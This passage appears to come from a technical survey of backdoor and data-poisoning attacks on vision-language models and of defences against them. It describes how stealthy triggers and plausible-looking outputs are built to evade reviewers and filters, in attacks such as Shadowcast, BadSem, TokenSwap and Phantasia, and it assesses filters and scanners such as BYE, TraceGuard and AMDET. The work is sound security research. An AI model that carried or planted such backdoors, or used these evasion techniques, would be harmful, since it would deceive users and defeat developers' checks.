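The nearest direct test with images is from 2021, when Carlini and Terzis poisoned the training of CLIP-type models in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*. An attack with 300 poisoned examples worked equally well whether the dataset had 50,000 examples or 3 million. With 75 poisoned examples, the attack worked on datasets of up to a million examples and weakened on larger ones. The number of poisoned examples therefore mattered most, but a large enough dataset could still dilute a small number of them.

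In that experiment, the encoder was being trained, so it could learn to recognise the trigger. The result may differ with a frozen encoder. Under the formula $p = k/(k+m)$, only the share of poisoned examples matters when the model can't distinguish triggered inputs from clean ones. If it can distinguish them perfectly, clean examples no longer counteract poisoned ones, and the attacker needs only enough poisoned examples for the model to link the trigger to the target output. By this reasoning, the number of poisoned examples should matter for text triggers and conspicuous image triggers, while their share should matter more for a patch that barely changes the encoder's output.

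The available evidence on vision-language models is indirect:

- In *VL-Trojan*, a plain patch succeeded 37.3% of the time with 116 poisoned examples, a rate of 0.5%. In the later study of restyled data, whose main model was also OpenFlamingo, a plain patch reached 81.3% with 700 examples in a dataset of 350,000, a rate of 0.2%. The count had risen and the share had fallen, which favours count, but the training data were also different.
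- In *BackdoorVLM*, the researchers kept 200 poisoned examples in the 20,000 and trained for up to five passes instead of two. The patch's success rose quickly for behaviours that depend on text, though it stayed unreliable for those that depend on the picture. Neither the count nor the share had changed, only the number of times the model saw each example.
- *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026) reports that three image triggers had no effect on LLaVA at a rate of 0.1%. VL-Trojan's optimised patch had exceeded 80% on OpenFlamingo at the same rate, so the share alone predicts little without knowing the trigger.
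- *Phantasia* (2026), an attack that adapts its answer to the picture, gained almost nothing from more poison. Going from 1,000 to 3,000 poisoned examples moved its success in question-answering from 73.07% to 73.27%.

The second result fits Souly and colleagues' suggestion that a model needs a certain number of successive training steps on poisoned data. If so, enough repetition may make even a weak image trigger usable, and the poisoned share of the training data would matter less than the formula implies. But repeating 200 examples is not the same as adding new ones, and none of these experiments varied the clean data while holding the poisoned examples fixed.

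No published study appears to include that test for visual instruction tuning. It would require adding the same 200 poisoned examples to datasets of, say, 2,000, 20,000 and 200,000 examples. At each size, a word trigger and a small patch trigger would each be tested with the encoder frozen and with the encoder being trained.

If an attacker needs to poison 1% of Qwen3-VL's tuning set, or 12,000 examples, they would probably have to control a whole source of data. If 200 examples are enough whatever the size of the dataset, a single contributor could supply them, and they would make up less than 0.02% of this set.

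## 2025 to 2026: triggers and outputs that look ordinary

A contributor who slips 200 poisoned examples into a dataset succeeds only if nobody finds and removes them. In most of the attacks described so far, something could give the attack away, such as a patch in a photograph, a rare word in the question or a fixed sentence in the answer. Since 2024, several research groups have tried to make attacks look ordinary, but they mean at least three different things by this:

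- The trigger occurs in normal use, so the attacker adds nothing to the input that a filter could find.
- The answer in a poisoned training example fits its picture and question, so a person reviewing the dataset sees nothing wrong.
- The malicious output fits the picture, so the user sees nothing wrong.

An attack can have one of these properties without the others. For example, Xu and colleagues attacked text-only models with rewritten instructions that sounded natural and came with correct labels, but the answers these instructions later triggered were plainly false.

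### Training pictures that match their captions

*Shadowcast* (2024) describes an attack that hides in the training data. Suppose the attacker wants a model to describe junk food as healthy. They take a photograph of a salad, $I_A$, with a caption that correctly describes a healthy meal. They then make small changes $\delta$ to the pixels so that the vision encoder $v$ returns nearly the same embedding as for a photograph of a burger, $I_B$:

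$$\min_{\delta}\; \lVert v(I_A+\delta) - v(I_B)\rVert \quad \text{with } \delta \text{ kept small}$$

A reviewer sees a salad with a caption about a salad, but the model receives the vectors of a burger with the same caption and learns to describe those vectors as healthy food. It can then describe an unaltered photograph of a burger as healthy food.

The attacker therefore doesn't need to alter the user's picture or question. Strictly speaking, this is poisoning without a trigger, like AutoPoison, because anyone who photographs a burger may get the false answer. *Shadowcast* presents this as a greater danger than jailbreaks, because most people use these models for harmless purposes and jailbreaks don't affect them.

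The paper contrasts its poisoned pairs, which it calls undetectable by human inspection, with poisoned text, which a reviewer can recognise by reading. The comparison is reasonable because the visible picture and the caption agree. But the attack depends on moving one concept's embedding close to another's, which may be possible only for related concepts, unlike the car and banana in *BackdoorVLM*.

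Later papers often test a different attack under the original's name. *Concept-Guided Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models* (Shen, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) reports success rates of 84% to 89% for Shadowcast on LLaVA captions. In its version, faint noise in the user's picture makes the model insert a fixed phrase, so the caption no longer agrees with the picture, which was the point of the original attack.

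### A question that doesn't match its picture

*Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models with Stealthy Semantic Manipulation* (Zhong, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes BadSem, an attack triggered by a mismatch between an image and the question about it. The image is unaltered and the question is in normal English. In one example, the photograph showed a cat in a green tie, and the question asked what colour tie the dog was wearing. A clean LLaVA ignored the mistake and answered "green", while the backdoored model gave a fixed, alarming word. When the question correctly mentioned a cat, both models answered "green".

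BadSem is a data-level attack. Zhong and colleagues took questions from two public datasets, choosing ones that mention a colour or a common animal, vehicle or food. They changed that word in the question or edited the picture, then replaced the answer with the attacker's word. They kept an altered pair if at least two of three vision-language models answered that the thing named in the question was missing from the picture.

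One study used LoRA to tune LLaVA-1.5, two sizes of Qwen2-VL and the 11-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 Vision on 5,000 clean examples and 250 poisoned ones. The attack succeeded 99.2% to 100% of the time with altered questions and 91.0% to 98.6% with edited pictures. With only 50 poisoned examples, altered object names still worked 88.9% to 96.0% of the time on Llama and the larger Qwen2-VL.

These rates are generous to the attack. For each picture and question, Zhong and colleagues tried several mismatches and counted a success if any of them produced the attacker's word. If a single mismatch works with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, $K$ attempts succeed with probability

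$$1-(1-p)^K.$$

With $p = 0.6$ and five independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 99%. An attacker who has only one attempt should expect a lower success rate than the headline figure. The researchers also plot a stricter measure that counts every attempt, and it rises with the share of poisoned examples.

The model seems to compare the picture with the question. When Zhong and colleagues trained models on pictures with edited objects, then tested them on unedited pictures with altered questions, the attack succeeded 93.4% to 99.6% of the time. Traces left by the editing software can't explain this, because the test pictures had none. The attack transferred less well for colours, and its success rate against Llama on one dataset fell from 95.0% to 40.2%.

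However, the models reacted mainly to the kind of error they were trained on. Models trained on wrong colours seldom reacted to wrong objects, or the reverse, with success rates mostly below 15%. One set of results suggests that training is unstable. With altered object names, the larger Qwen2-VL reached a success rate of 94.9% after training on 5,000 clean examples and 50 poisoned ones. It reached 47.2% with the same 50 poisoned examples and 1,000 clean ones, and 35.9% with 150 poisoned and 3,000 clean. Neither the number of poisoned examples nor their share explains this pattern.

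Zhong and colleagues tried two defences. A standing instruction not to answer misleading questions had almost no effect, and further tuning on 500 clean examples left attack success rates between 81% and 100%.

A trigger that occurs naturally can also activate the backdoor without an attacker. The attacker's word generally appeared in less than 0.5% of answers to questions that correctly named an object, though the rate reached 2.1% when the larger Qwen2-VL was tuned on only 1,000 clean examples. The rate reached 6.8% for LLaVA on questions that correctly named a colour. If one question in ten mentions a colour, a service using that model would produce the word about 680 times per 100,000 questions. Adding clean examples with matching colours to the training data cut LLaVA's rate from over 4% to under 0.5%, but an attacker would have to contribute those examples too.

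Users' honest mistakes are probably a bigger problem for the attacker. Zhong and colleagues point out that children call every tablet an iPad, colour-blind people name the wrong colour, and anyone can misread a blurry photograph. The published false-alarm rates don't include these cases, because an activation on a mismatched question counts as correct even when the user made an honest mistake. If 1% of users' questions contain such a mistake and the trigger works 95% of the time, the word appears another 950 times in 100,000 questions, often enough that someone would soon notice a conspicuous word.

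### An ordinary object as the trigger

Shen and colleagues used an even simpler trigger. In the first of their two attacks, a backdoored model adds the attacker's phrase to its caption when the picture clearly shows a chosen concept, such as a dog.

A small classifier first gives every training picture $I$ a score $g(I)$ between 0 and 1 for how strongly the concept is present. The attacker inserts the phrase into the captions of pictures that score above a threshold $\alpha$, chosen so that about 1% of the pictures qualify. The model then trains on both groups with the loss

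$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}} + \gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{poisoned}},$$

where $\gamma$ sets the weight of the poisoned examples. The encoder and language model stay frozen, and only the connector learns.

Using a dog as the trigger avoids the difficulty that *VL-Trojan* had to overcome with a frozen encoder. An encoder such as CLIP already gives pictures with and without a dog different embeddings, because the captions it was pretrained on mention dogs, so the attacker can use that existing difference.

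On LLaVA, the attack succeeded 95.8% to 100% of the time on three captioning datasets and 98.1% of the time in question answering. It also survived a defence that passes each picture through an autoencoder, a network that compresses and redraws it. Redrawing destroyed the pixel triggers of the competing attacks, but this attack's trigger is an object in the picture, such as a dog, which is still recognisable after redrawing.

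The attacker must control the training loss as well as the data, though, because the attack relies on giving poisoned examples extra weight. On LLaVA with the Flickr8k dataset, it never succeeded when this weight, $\gamma$, was 1, and it reached 100% success only when $\gamma$ was very large. Such a large weight may be necessary because the threshold separates pictures with a prominent dog from pictures with a less prominent one, and their embeddings can be close together.

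The measured rates are also based on few pictures. In an example from Shen and colleagues, 30 of 1,000 test pictures exceed the threshold. Even 30 successes out of 30 would be compatible with a true rate of about 90%. Performance on clean inputs fell too. LLaVA's CIDEr score on COCO dropped from 137.8 to 118.0, and BLIP-2's dropped from 144.5 to 139.9.

Those clean scores come only from pictures below the threshold. An owner who tests the model on an ordinary collection will include some pictures above it. If 1% of 1,000 pictures are above the threshold, about ten captions will contain the attacker's phrase. The average score may hardly change, but anyone who reads the captions will probably notice. Dogs are common in photographs, so ordinary pictures can activate this backdoor by accident, whereas a backdoor triggered by a patch that nobody else uses can stay dormant for years.

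The main results do not show how often the backdoor activates accidentally on pictures where the concept is present but below the threshold. Such activations could cause some of the loss in clean caption quality.

The second attack replaces a word instead of adding a phrase. It aims to make the model call a cat something else, usually another animal, although none of the captions used to plant the backdoor mentions a cat. During training, Shen and colleagues attach an extra layer whose units stand for concepts, find the units that contribute most to the word "cat", and train the model to keep them at zero. They then discard the layer. The captions are all correct, so the manipulation is entirely in the training procedure.

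The attack's success rate was 34.1% on Flickr8k, 70.5% on Flickr30k and 98.9% on COCO. A caption counted as a success if it failed to mention a cat when a clean model's caption did. Cats were not entirely "unseen" in training, because the researchers left cat captions in the data for the earlier stage, when they trained the concept layer.

Yin, Ye and colleagues' shadow-activated backdoors (2025) use a similar condition in conversations. The model inserts the attacker's content when its answer concerns a chosen object. In BadVLMDriver, a 2024 attack on driving models, the trigger is a physical object. An attacker could place one beside a road without access to the car's camera or software, but someone else could also put one there by chance.

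### Input length as the trigger

*MetaBackdoor* describes a backdoor in text-only models that needs no visible trigger. The backdoor activates when the input meets a condition on its length, such as exceeding a certain number of tokens. To process tokens in order, a language model receives information about their positions as well as their content, and the backdoor responds to the positions. Any text of the right length can activate it, so a filter that searches for suspicious words won't detect the trigger.

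Input length is the extreme case of an ordinary trigger because every input has a length, and it carries the greatest risk of accidental activation. A threshold that 5% of normal inputs exceed would activate the backdoor on all of those inputs. The paper also describes a version that requires both the right length and particular content, which makes accidental activation rarer but once again gives a filter something to detect.

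The backdoor still worked about 40% of the time after tuning on an unrelated task, which suggests that a link to position can partly survive retraining. Nobody appears to have tested a length trigger in a vision-language model. In a model that uses more vectors for larger pictures, picture size would also affect sequence length, so an attacker might be able to set off the backdoor by resizing an image.

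### The right objects in the wrong roles

A fixed phrase is easy to spot in an answer, whatever the trigger. In *TokenSwap*, Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2026) tried to make the output less conspicuous. If the correct caption is "a dog is chasing a boy", their backdoored model writes "a boy is chasing a dog". The sentence is grammatical and names both objects in the picture, but it reverses their roles.

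The trigger is a small patch of random noise added to the picture, so it does not look ordinary. The attacker controls training and by default poisons half of the examples. The attack had a 75.0% success rate on BLIP-2 at a poisoning rate of 10%, the lowest that Zhang and colleagues tested.

A swap affects only a couple of words in each caption, so the ordinary loss gives it little weight. The attack therefore increases the weight $w_j$ of each swapped token $j$ according to the probability $p_j$ that the model gives it:

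$$w_j = 1 + \alpha\,(1-p_j)^{\gamma}$$

All other tokens have a weight of 1. With $\alpha = 4$ and $\gamma = 2$, for example, a swapped word with a probability of 0.1 gets a weight of 4.24, while one with a probability of 0.9 gets 1.04, so training concentrates on the swaps the model has not yet learned.

| Dataset | TokenSwap's success rate over five models |
|---|---|
| Flickr8k | 85.2–91.4% |
| Flickr30k | 73.0–85.2% |
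| COCO | 57.8–77.3% |

The models were BLIP-2, InstructBLIP, two sizes of LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL. Captions for clean pictures stayed about as good as before.

Zhang and colleagues argue that a swap exploits a weakness of CLIP-type encoders, which identify objects well but represent the relations between them poorly. They compared pictures that differed only in arrangement, such as a circle to the left of a square and the reverse. The two embeddings had a cosine similarity of 0.995, whereas changing a man into a woman gave only 0.317. However, LLaVA receives a separate vector for each part of a picture, so one similarity score for the whole picture may hide differences that the language model can use.

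From this they derive a theorem that a swapped caption is easier to induce than an unrelated one, because its embedding is closer to that of the correct caption. Their own experiments suggest the opposite. A clean model gives the swapped words very low probabilities, and without the special weights the attack succeeded only 45% to 79% of the time on Flickr30k, despite the high poisoning rate. Attacks with a fixed output often approach 100% success with far fewer poisoned examples. The encoder may represent the two captions similarly, but training still has to raise the probabilities that the language model gives the swapped words.

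The photograph itself has some effect. When Zhang and colleagues replaced all the photographs with black images and kept only the patch, LLaVA did not learn to swap at all.

To measure how noticeable the captions are, they asked GPT-4o-mini to flag abnormal ones:

| Attack | No extra information | With a correct caption | With a correct caption and a description of the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrojVLM | 97.1% | 100% | 100% |
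| MABA | 100% | 97.1% | 100% |
| TokenSwap | 15.7% | 57.1% | 100% |

The 15.7% result is the main evidence that TokenSwap is stealthy. In that test, GPT-4o-mini was instructed to judge whether the caption was a natural and plausible description of a real-world image, but Zhang and colleagues do not mention giving it the photograph. Without the photograph, it could judge only whether the sentence sounded odd, not whether it was true. A user can check the caption against the photograph, and even adding a single correct caption for comparison raised detection to 57.1%, though false alarms also rose from 2.9% to 11.4%. Some outputs would look odd even without the photograph, such as one in which kangaroos pet a woman.

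Tuning on clean data reduced the attack's success rate on LLaVA from 89.1% to 68.9%, and the most effective of the other defences reduced it to 56.2%. Without the special weights, the same two defences reduced it to 44.7% and 49.8%, respectively.

### A true answer to another question

*Phantasia* keeps the relations in the picture correct and changes the question instead. When the trigger is present, the model ignores what the user asked and answers a hidden question that the attacker chose in advance. Writing $q$ for the user's question, $q_t$ for the hidden one and $\tau$ for the trigger, the attacker wants

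$$f(I+\tau,\, q) = f(I,\, q_t).$$

If the hidden question is which colours stand out most, the model gives different answers for a photograph of a football match and one of a beach, and no phrase repeats across outputs. The hidden question has to suit most pictures. With a question about which sport people are playing, the model would give the same refusal for every picture without a sport.

The attacker trains two copies of the model. The first, the teacher, receives the hidden question and learns to answer it. The second, the student, receives only the user's question and learns to imitate the teacher:

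$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{attention}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{output}}$$

The first term in the student model's training loss is the ordinary loss on clean and poisoned answers. The second falls as the student's attention over the picture gets closer to the teacher's, and the third falls as its word probabilities get closer to the teacher's. The attacker then releases the student.

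In question answering, the original BLIP model gave an answer similar to the expected one 55.2% of the time on VQAv2 and 73.1% on OK-VQA. On OK-VQA, BLIP-2 reached 68.5% and LLaVA 43.1%. In captioning, where the hidden task was to write an advertising slogan, the rates were 11% to 20%. In a separate automatic check, the output followed the hidden task every time. These results are compatible because a model can write a slogan for every picture without matching the reference slogan.

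The second copy of the model adds little. Ordinary tuning on poisoned data reached 72.7% on OK-VQA, compared with 73.1% for the full method. As with TrojVLM, most of the effect comes from training on enough poisoned examples.

A user is more likely to accept the output when the hidden question is close to the one they asked. Someone who asks which sport is being played will notice something wrong if the model answers "green and white", even if the colours are right. A slogan may also surprise a user who wanted a description. *Phantasia* gives a more worrying example where a driving system asks for the closest object and the model names the second closest. That answer would be hard to recognise as false, but the experiments did not test any hidden question that close to the user's own.

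The outputs got past a filter that removes words that make a sentence less natural. A second filter, which checks whether the answer stays the same when the picture changes, failed to detect the attack when the hidden question called for the usual kind of answer. It detected the attack when a short answer replaced a caption or a full sentence replaced a short answer.

The trigger is faint random noise, which *Phantasia* describes as natural because cameras produce similar noise in poor light. If so, a grainy photograph taken at night could set off the backdoor by accident. On test photographs without added noise, the models matched the hidden answer 1.3% to 3.5% of the time, and some of those matches may be coincidence. The experiments include no test on naturally noisy photographs, where accidental triggering would be most likely.

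### Invisible triggers

A trigger that does not occur in normal use can still be hard to see. *FreqDoor* (Prodhan, Hasan and Bhuiyan, 2026) spreads its trigger thinly over the whole picture. Any image can be written as a sum of waves, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). The phases carry most of a picture's visible structure, so the attack leaves them unchanged and mixes some of the amplitudes with those of a second image.

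Prodhan and colleagues trained only the connector, with four poisoned examples for every six clean ones. The attack succeeded at least 98.4% of the time on Flickr8k with BLIP-2, InstructBLIP and LLaVA. On COCO, the rates were 89.3%, 83.6% and 54.5%, respectively. The output is an otherwise normal caption with the attacker's text inserted, so it is at least as conspicuous as TrojVLM's.

Ordinary image processing makes this trigger less effective. JPEG compression, which many websites apply to uploaded pictures, reduced the success rate on Flickr8k to between 53% and 64%. Blurring reduced it to 8.5% on LLaVA. A detector that looks for unusual patterns inside the model separated triggered from clean pictures almost perfectly on BLIP-2, with a score of 0.99, where 0.5 is chance. On LLaVA it scored 0.58. A trigger that people can't see can therefore still be detectable, depending on the model.

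MTAttack's several triggers give the attacker more choice of output, but the answers do not adapt to the picture as they do in *Phantasia*.

### What a reviewer or user would see

The table compares the attacks on vision-language models by what is visible at each stage.

| Attack | Trigger in normal use? | Does the training answer fit? | Does the malicious output fit the picture? |
|---|---|---|---|
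| Shadowcast | Yes, an unaltered photograph | Yes | No, it names the wrong concept |
| BadSem | Yes, a mistaken question | No, a fixed word | No |
| Concept-guided, added phrase | Yes, a common object | No, it contains the phrase | Yes, apart from the phrase |
| Concept-guided, replaced word | Yes, a common object | Yes | Yes, apart from one object |
| TokenSwap | No, a noise patch | Right objects, wrong roles | Right objects, wrong roles |
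| Phantasia | No, added noise | It fits the picture but not the question | Yes, but not the question |
| FreqDoor | No, an invisible change | No, it contains the inserted text | Yes, apart from the inserted text |

No attack has a plain yes in every column. This is partly because an output that fully fits both the picture and the question is usually a correct answer. The exceptions are answers that are slanted or incomplete but contain nothing false, as when virtual prompt injection made a text model's answers about a politician more negative. None of the attacks in the table is designed to produce such answers.

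The evidence about what people would notice is thin. In the *TokenSwap* experiments, people checked whether GPT-4o-mini had recognised swaps correctly, and agreed with it 97.3% of the time. This supports the measured success rate but does not show whether a user would spot a swapped caption. *Phantasia* relies on automatic scores throughout. Neither paper includes a direct test, which would show people pictures with a mixture of correct and malicious answers, without mentioning the attack to them, and count how many malicious answers they reported.

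Whether a person would notice a false answer matters less if software acts on it before anyone reads it. Both papers use driving to illustrate this danger, and *TokenSwap* gives the hypothetical example of a system that confuses the roles of a pedestrian and a vehicle. But their experiments tested the attacks on captions and general questions about photographs, and neither paper measured what a driving system would do with a false answer.

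## 2025 to 2026: filtering, detecting and removing backdoors

A developer can't rely on reviewers or users to notice a well-made backdoor, so defences look for it in the dataset, the weights or the model's internal signals. Some act before or during tuning, some on the finished model, and some each time the model receives a picture.

### Filtering with the model's own attention

*Backdoor Cleaning without External Guidance in MLLM Fine-tuning* (Rong, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents BYE, a filter designed for companies that sell fine-tuning as a service and train on whatever their customers upload. The defender needs the dataset and full access to the model, but doesn't need clean examples or knowledge of the trigger.

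BYE relies on attention, which determines how much the model draws on each part of its input. A backdoored model spreads its attention over many parts of a clean picture, but concentrates on the trigger when a picture contains a patch. The filter works as follows:

1. Tune the model on the uploaded data, including any poison, so that it learns the backdoor.
2. Run the tuned model on every training example. In each layer, record how much attention the model gives to each image vector as it begins its answer.
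3. Calculate the entropy of that attention, which is low when a few vectors receive most of it.
4. Keep only the layers in which the entropies form two well-separated groups.
5. Average each example's entropy over those layers, divide the examples into two groups and delete the group with the lower values.
6. Tune the model again on the remaining examples.

If $A_t$ is the share of attention that goes to image vector $t$, the entropy is

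$$H = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} A_t \log A_t.$$

LLaVA-1.5 has 576 image vectors. Attention spread evenly over all of them has an entropy of 6.36. If four vectors share 90% of it and the others share the rest evenly, the entropy is 2.21. For step 4, BYE fits two bell curves to a layer's entropies, with means $\mu_1,\mu_2$ and standard deviations $\sigma_1,\sigma_2$, and keeps the layer if

$$\frac{|\mu_1-\mu_2|}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}} \ge 2.$$

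This should work when the encoder is frozen because tuning can't change the vectors the encoder produces for a patch, so the language model has to learn to use the few vectors that the patch affects most. If the encoder were also trained, it could spread the trigger's signal over the whole picture, and attention would be less likely to concentrate on a few vectors.

Rong and colleagues put a small black square in 10% of the training pictures and gave them all the same false answer.

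| Model and data | Poison found | Success before | Success after | Clean score before | Clean score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, science questions | 94.7% | 97.3% | 0.1% | 91.7 | 89.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5, diagrams | 86.4% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 80.5 | 83.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5, captions | 80.3% | 82.8% | 1.4% | 71.0 | 70.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5, satellite pictures | 99.4% | 99.9% | 0.0% | 72.0 | 72.8 |
| InternVL2.5, science questions | 97.9% | 97.1% | 9.0% | 91.5 | 92.1 |
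| InternVL2.5, diagrams | 91.0% | 92.1% | 6.9% | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| InternVL2.5, captions | 82.0% | 76.6% | 12.4% | 48.6 | 47.2 |
| InternVL2.5, satellite pictures | 99.8% | 99.8% | 7.2% | 65.2 | 66.1 |

The remaining attack success rates are near zero for LLaVA but not for InternVL, although the paper's abstract describes them as near zero. Deleting a random fifth of the data barely weakened the attack on either model, so the benefit comes from which examples BYE removes.

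BYE missed about 197 of the 1,000 poisoned captions on LLaVA, yet the backdoor almost disappeared. The remaining captions may have been too few for a small-patch trigger to work. In the *BackdoorVLM* benchmark, 200 examples with such a patch never made LLaVA refuse or add the attacker's text. A text trigger worked almost every time with 200 examples, so the backdoor would probably survive a filter that missed a fifth of 1,000 such examples.

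The InternVL results are harder to explain. BYE missed only about two of the 1,000 poisoned satellite pictures, but the attack still succeeded 7.2% of the time. The paper doesn't give a success rate for InternVL tuned only on clean data, which would show whether a backdoor is responsible.

BYE could also easily miss triggers that attract less attention than the black square. When Rong and colleagues raised the separation threshold from 2 to 3, the filter found no usable layer even with the black square.

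### Agreement among several features

Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *TraceGuard*, filter a dataset before anyone tunes a model on it. They start from the idea that a small number of poisoned examples can succeed only if they all push the model the same way. For one linear layer, let $h_i$ be the layer's input for example $i$ and $\delta_i$ the gradient of the loss at its output. The agreement between two examples' weight gradients $g_i$ and $g_j$ is then

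$$\langle g_i, g_j\rangle = \langle h_i, h_j\rangle\,\langle \delta_i, \delta_j\rangle.$$

Poisoned examples with the same target output tend to have similar values of $\delta$. If their inputs are also similar, their effects on the weights add up instead of cancelling out.

A defender can't calculate $\delta$ without training the model, so TraceGuard looks for indirect signs in embeddings from a fixed copy of CLIP. One of its six features measures whether similar pictures have similar texts. For example $i$, it takes the $k$ pictures most similar to picture $i$, a set called $\mathcal{N}(i)$, and compares their text embeddings $e_j$ with its own:

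$$S(i) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j\in\mathcal{N}(i)} \langle e_i, e_j\rangle$$

A second feature does the reverse, starting from similar texts. Two more measure other mismatches between a picture's neighbours and its text's neighbours. The last two detect phrases that recur across the dataset and phrases whose removal makes a text more like those of similar pictures.

Suppose an attacker adds the same sentence to the captions of 100 unrelated photographs. The captions become similar even though the photographs are not, and deleting the sentence from a caption makes that caption fit photographs like its own better. This pattern is visible across the dataset even if each image-caption pair looks plausible on its own.

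No single feature exposes every attack, so TraceGuard combines the six features into five rankings and counts how many rank each example in the top 10%. It then looks for a group of examples whose average count is much higher than that of the others. It adjusts this group using either unusual phrases that its members share or a sharp drop in a feature's values. The defender doesn't have to know the poisoning rate.

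Across 19 attacks, the filter removed an average of 98.4% of the poisoned examples and 5.4% of the clean ones. Nine of the attacks target the tuning of vision-language models. These include MP-Nav, which chooses the most effective concepts and examples to poison, and CBV, a clean-label attack.

| Attack | Poison removed | Clean examples removed | Fall in attack success (points) | Change in clean score (points) |
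|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadowcast | 100% | 7.4% | 97.0 | −18.8 |
| MP-Nav | 100% | 4.5% | 93.7 | −14.2 |
| Shadow-activated backdoor | 99.5% | 16.2% | 95.5 | +1.7 |
| VL-Trojan | 100% | 9.6% | 96.1 | −1.2 |
| TrojVLM | 100% | 0.0% | 69.9 | +0.8 |
| BadSem | 99.2% | 5.3% | 74.0 | +0.1 |
| TokenSwap | 92.1% | 7.9% | 43.3 | −9.7 |
| Concept-guided | 100% | 0.0% | 68.5 | +19.4 |
| CBV | 90.0% | 5.8% | −2.4 | −0.2 |

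This coverage is much broader than BYE's and includes natural triggers and training answers that fit their pictures. CBV is a weak test of the filter, because the attack succeeded only 4.4% of the time before filtering. TokenSwap still succeeded 39.2% of the time in this comparison but only 6.3% in a separate run, so single results may be unreliable.

After Shadowcast, the clean score was just as low when Li and colleagues removed only the poisoned examples, so the drop in clean performance is not mainly due to deleted clean examples. Robust Instruction Tuning, a rival defence that changes the tuning procedure, stopped VL-Trojan about as well but cut the clean score by 92.4 points.

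TraceGuard has three weaknesses that matter in practice:

- **False alarms:** it removed 5% to 10% of datasets that contained no poison, and 20% of a mixture of clean sources. A deletion is therefore weak evidence of an attack.
- **Dependence on the encoder:** with four other pretrained encoders, it still found all the poison from VL-Trojan and TrojVLM. With three of the four, it found none of MP-Nav's.
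- **Unpredictable results at low poisoning rates:** against BadCLIP++, an attack on CLIP-type training, it found every poisoned example in the main test, where the removal figures imply a rate of about 0.3%. In another test with resampled data, it found none at any of four rates below 5%, although it deleted 10% of each dataset.

### Changing the loss during tuning

A defender can also keep every example and make the backdoor harder to learn. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Patch-based Cross-view Regularized Framework for Backdoor Defense*, start from the observation that a backdoored model gives its fixed answer even when part of the picture changes. During tuning, they show the model each picture $I$ together with a copy $\tilde I$ in which they have covered or scrambled a small random area. For one answer token, the loss is roughly

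$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} + \lambda_1\lVert\varphi(I)-\varphi(\tilde I)\rVert^2 + \lambda_2\cos(p,\tilde p) + \lambda_3\max(0,\,H_0-H(p)).$$

The first term is the ordinary tuning loss. The second keeps the model's internal features $\varphi$ similar for the two pictures, so that the model depends less on any small area. The third pushes the word probabilities $p$ and $\tilde p$ apart, which penalises an answer that never changes. The fourth penalises overconfidence, using a minimum entropy $H_0$.

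The third term may weaken normal answers along with the backdoor, because it penalises the model for giving the same answer after a small change to the picture, even when that answer is correct. If a car is red in both versions, for example, the loss penalises the model for saying so both times.

The results are consistent with this. With OpenFlamingo and a poisoning rate of 5%, six attacks succeeded 96.7% to 98.9% of the time on COCO without the defence and 27.1% to 58.6% with it. The defence also lowered CIDEr for a model tuned on clean data from 98.9 to 89.4. On Otter and BLIP-2, attacks still succeeded 30.6% to 60.4% of the time with the defence. For a small patch, the second term alone accounted for most of the improvement, reducing success from 98.1% to 65.6%, compared with 48.7% for the full method.

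The defence needs no clean dataset and adds no work once the model is in use, but it roughly doubles the computation for training. Fang and colleagues conclude that it works at very low poisoning rates and even against single poisoned examples, but they report experiments only at a 5% poisoning rate.

### Does low-rank tuning protect a model?

Vision-language backdoors often survive low-rank tuning (LoRA), although the later study of ProAttack described by Help Net Security found that it considerably weakened that attack on text models. Many developers already use LoRA to save memory, which would make it an attractive defence if it worked. But it failed to protect LLaVA in *BackdoorVLM*, and BadSem's mismatched questions triggered the backdoor up to 100% of the time in models tuned with it. Rong and colleagues also used LoRA throughout, and attacks on their undefended models succeeded between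 76.6% and 99.9% of the time.

Even a low-rank weight change can contain a backdoor. A rank-one change, $\Delta W = uv^{\top}$, can detect a trigger along direction $v$ and push the output along $u$. In a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, this takes only 8,192 numbers. *ProjLens* recreated most of a refusal backdoor from three such components in each of two layers. Rank could still affect how quickly a model learns the backdoor, but Rong and colleagues do not state the rank they used, so the two sets of results can't be compared at equal rank.

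The type of trigger doesn't explain the disagreement either. ProAttack uses a natural prompt and BYE's tests use a black square, but BadSem's triggers, like ProAttack's, are in ordinary English, and they survived LoRA.

The number of poisoned examples differs more. ProAttack's smallest experiments used only six, though at a high poisoning rate, while the vision-language experiments mostly used between 250 and 1,000. If low-rank tuning slows learning, it should weaken attacks with few poisoned examples the most.

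The answers in the poisoned examples are the most likely explanation. ProAttack leaves every answer correct, while the vision-language attacks train the model to give a false one. As in the text-only attacks, the model should learn the trigger faster from a false answer than from a correct one, which it can already partly predict. A low-rank update can change the weights in only a few directions, and training would tend to use those for the strongest signals first.

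The difference between the tasks could also explain the results. ProAttack mostly has to change a classification that the text already supports, whereas only the trigger explains a fixed sentence given in answer to a question about a picture. To separate these causes, researchers would have to run one attack at several LoRA ranks in the same vision-language model, with both correct and false answers. For now, LoRA may make clean-label poisoning harder, but developers shouldn't rely on it against an attacker who can write false answers.

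### Scanning a finished model

Someone who downloads a finished model usually has no training data to filter. In *Assimilation Matters*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) scan the weights of CLIP-type text encoders for backdoors activated by a text trigger. They found that when a sentence contains the trigger, a backdoored encoder gives all the sentence's tokens similar vectors, with an average cosine similarity of around 0.8. The trigger influences the other tokens' vectors so strongly that those tokens lose much of their own meaning.

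The scanner, called AMDET, searches for an embedding rather than guessing at words. The embedding must have the same effect when inserted into many ordinary sentences, and must change the suspect encoder's output much more than the official encoder's. The search can also succeed on a clean model, since even OpenAI's original CLIP has embeddings that behave like triggers, although nobody planted them. AMDET therefore checks how the loss changes around the embedding it finds. The loss tends to form a smooth bowl around a planted backdoor and an irregular surface around an accidental one.

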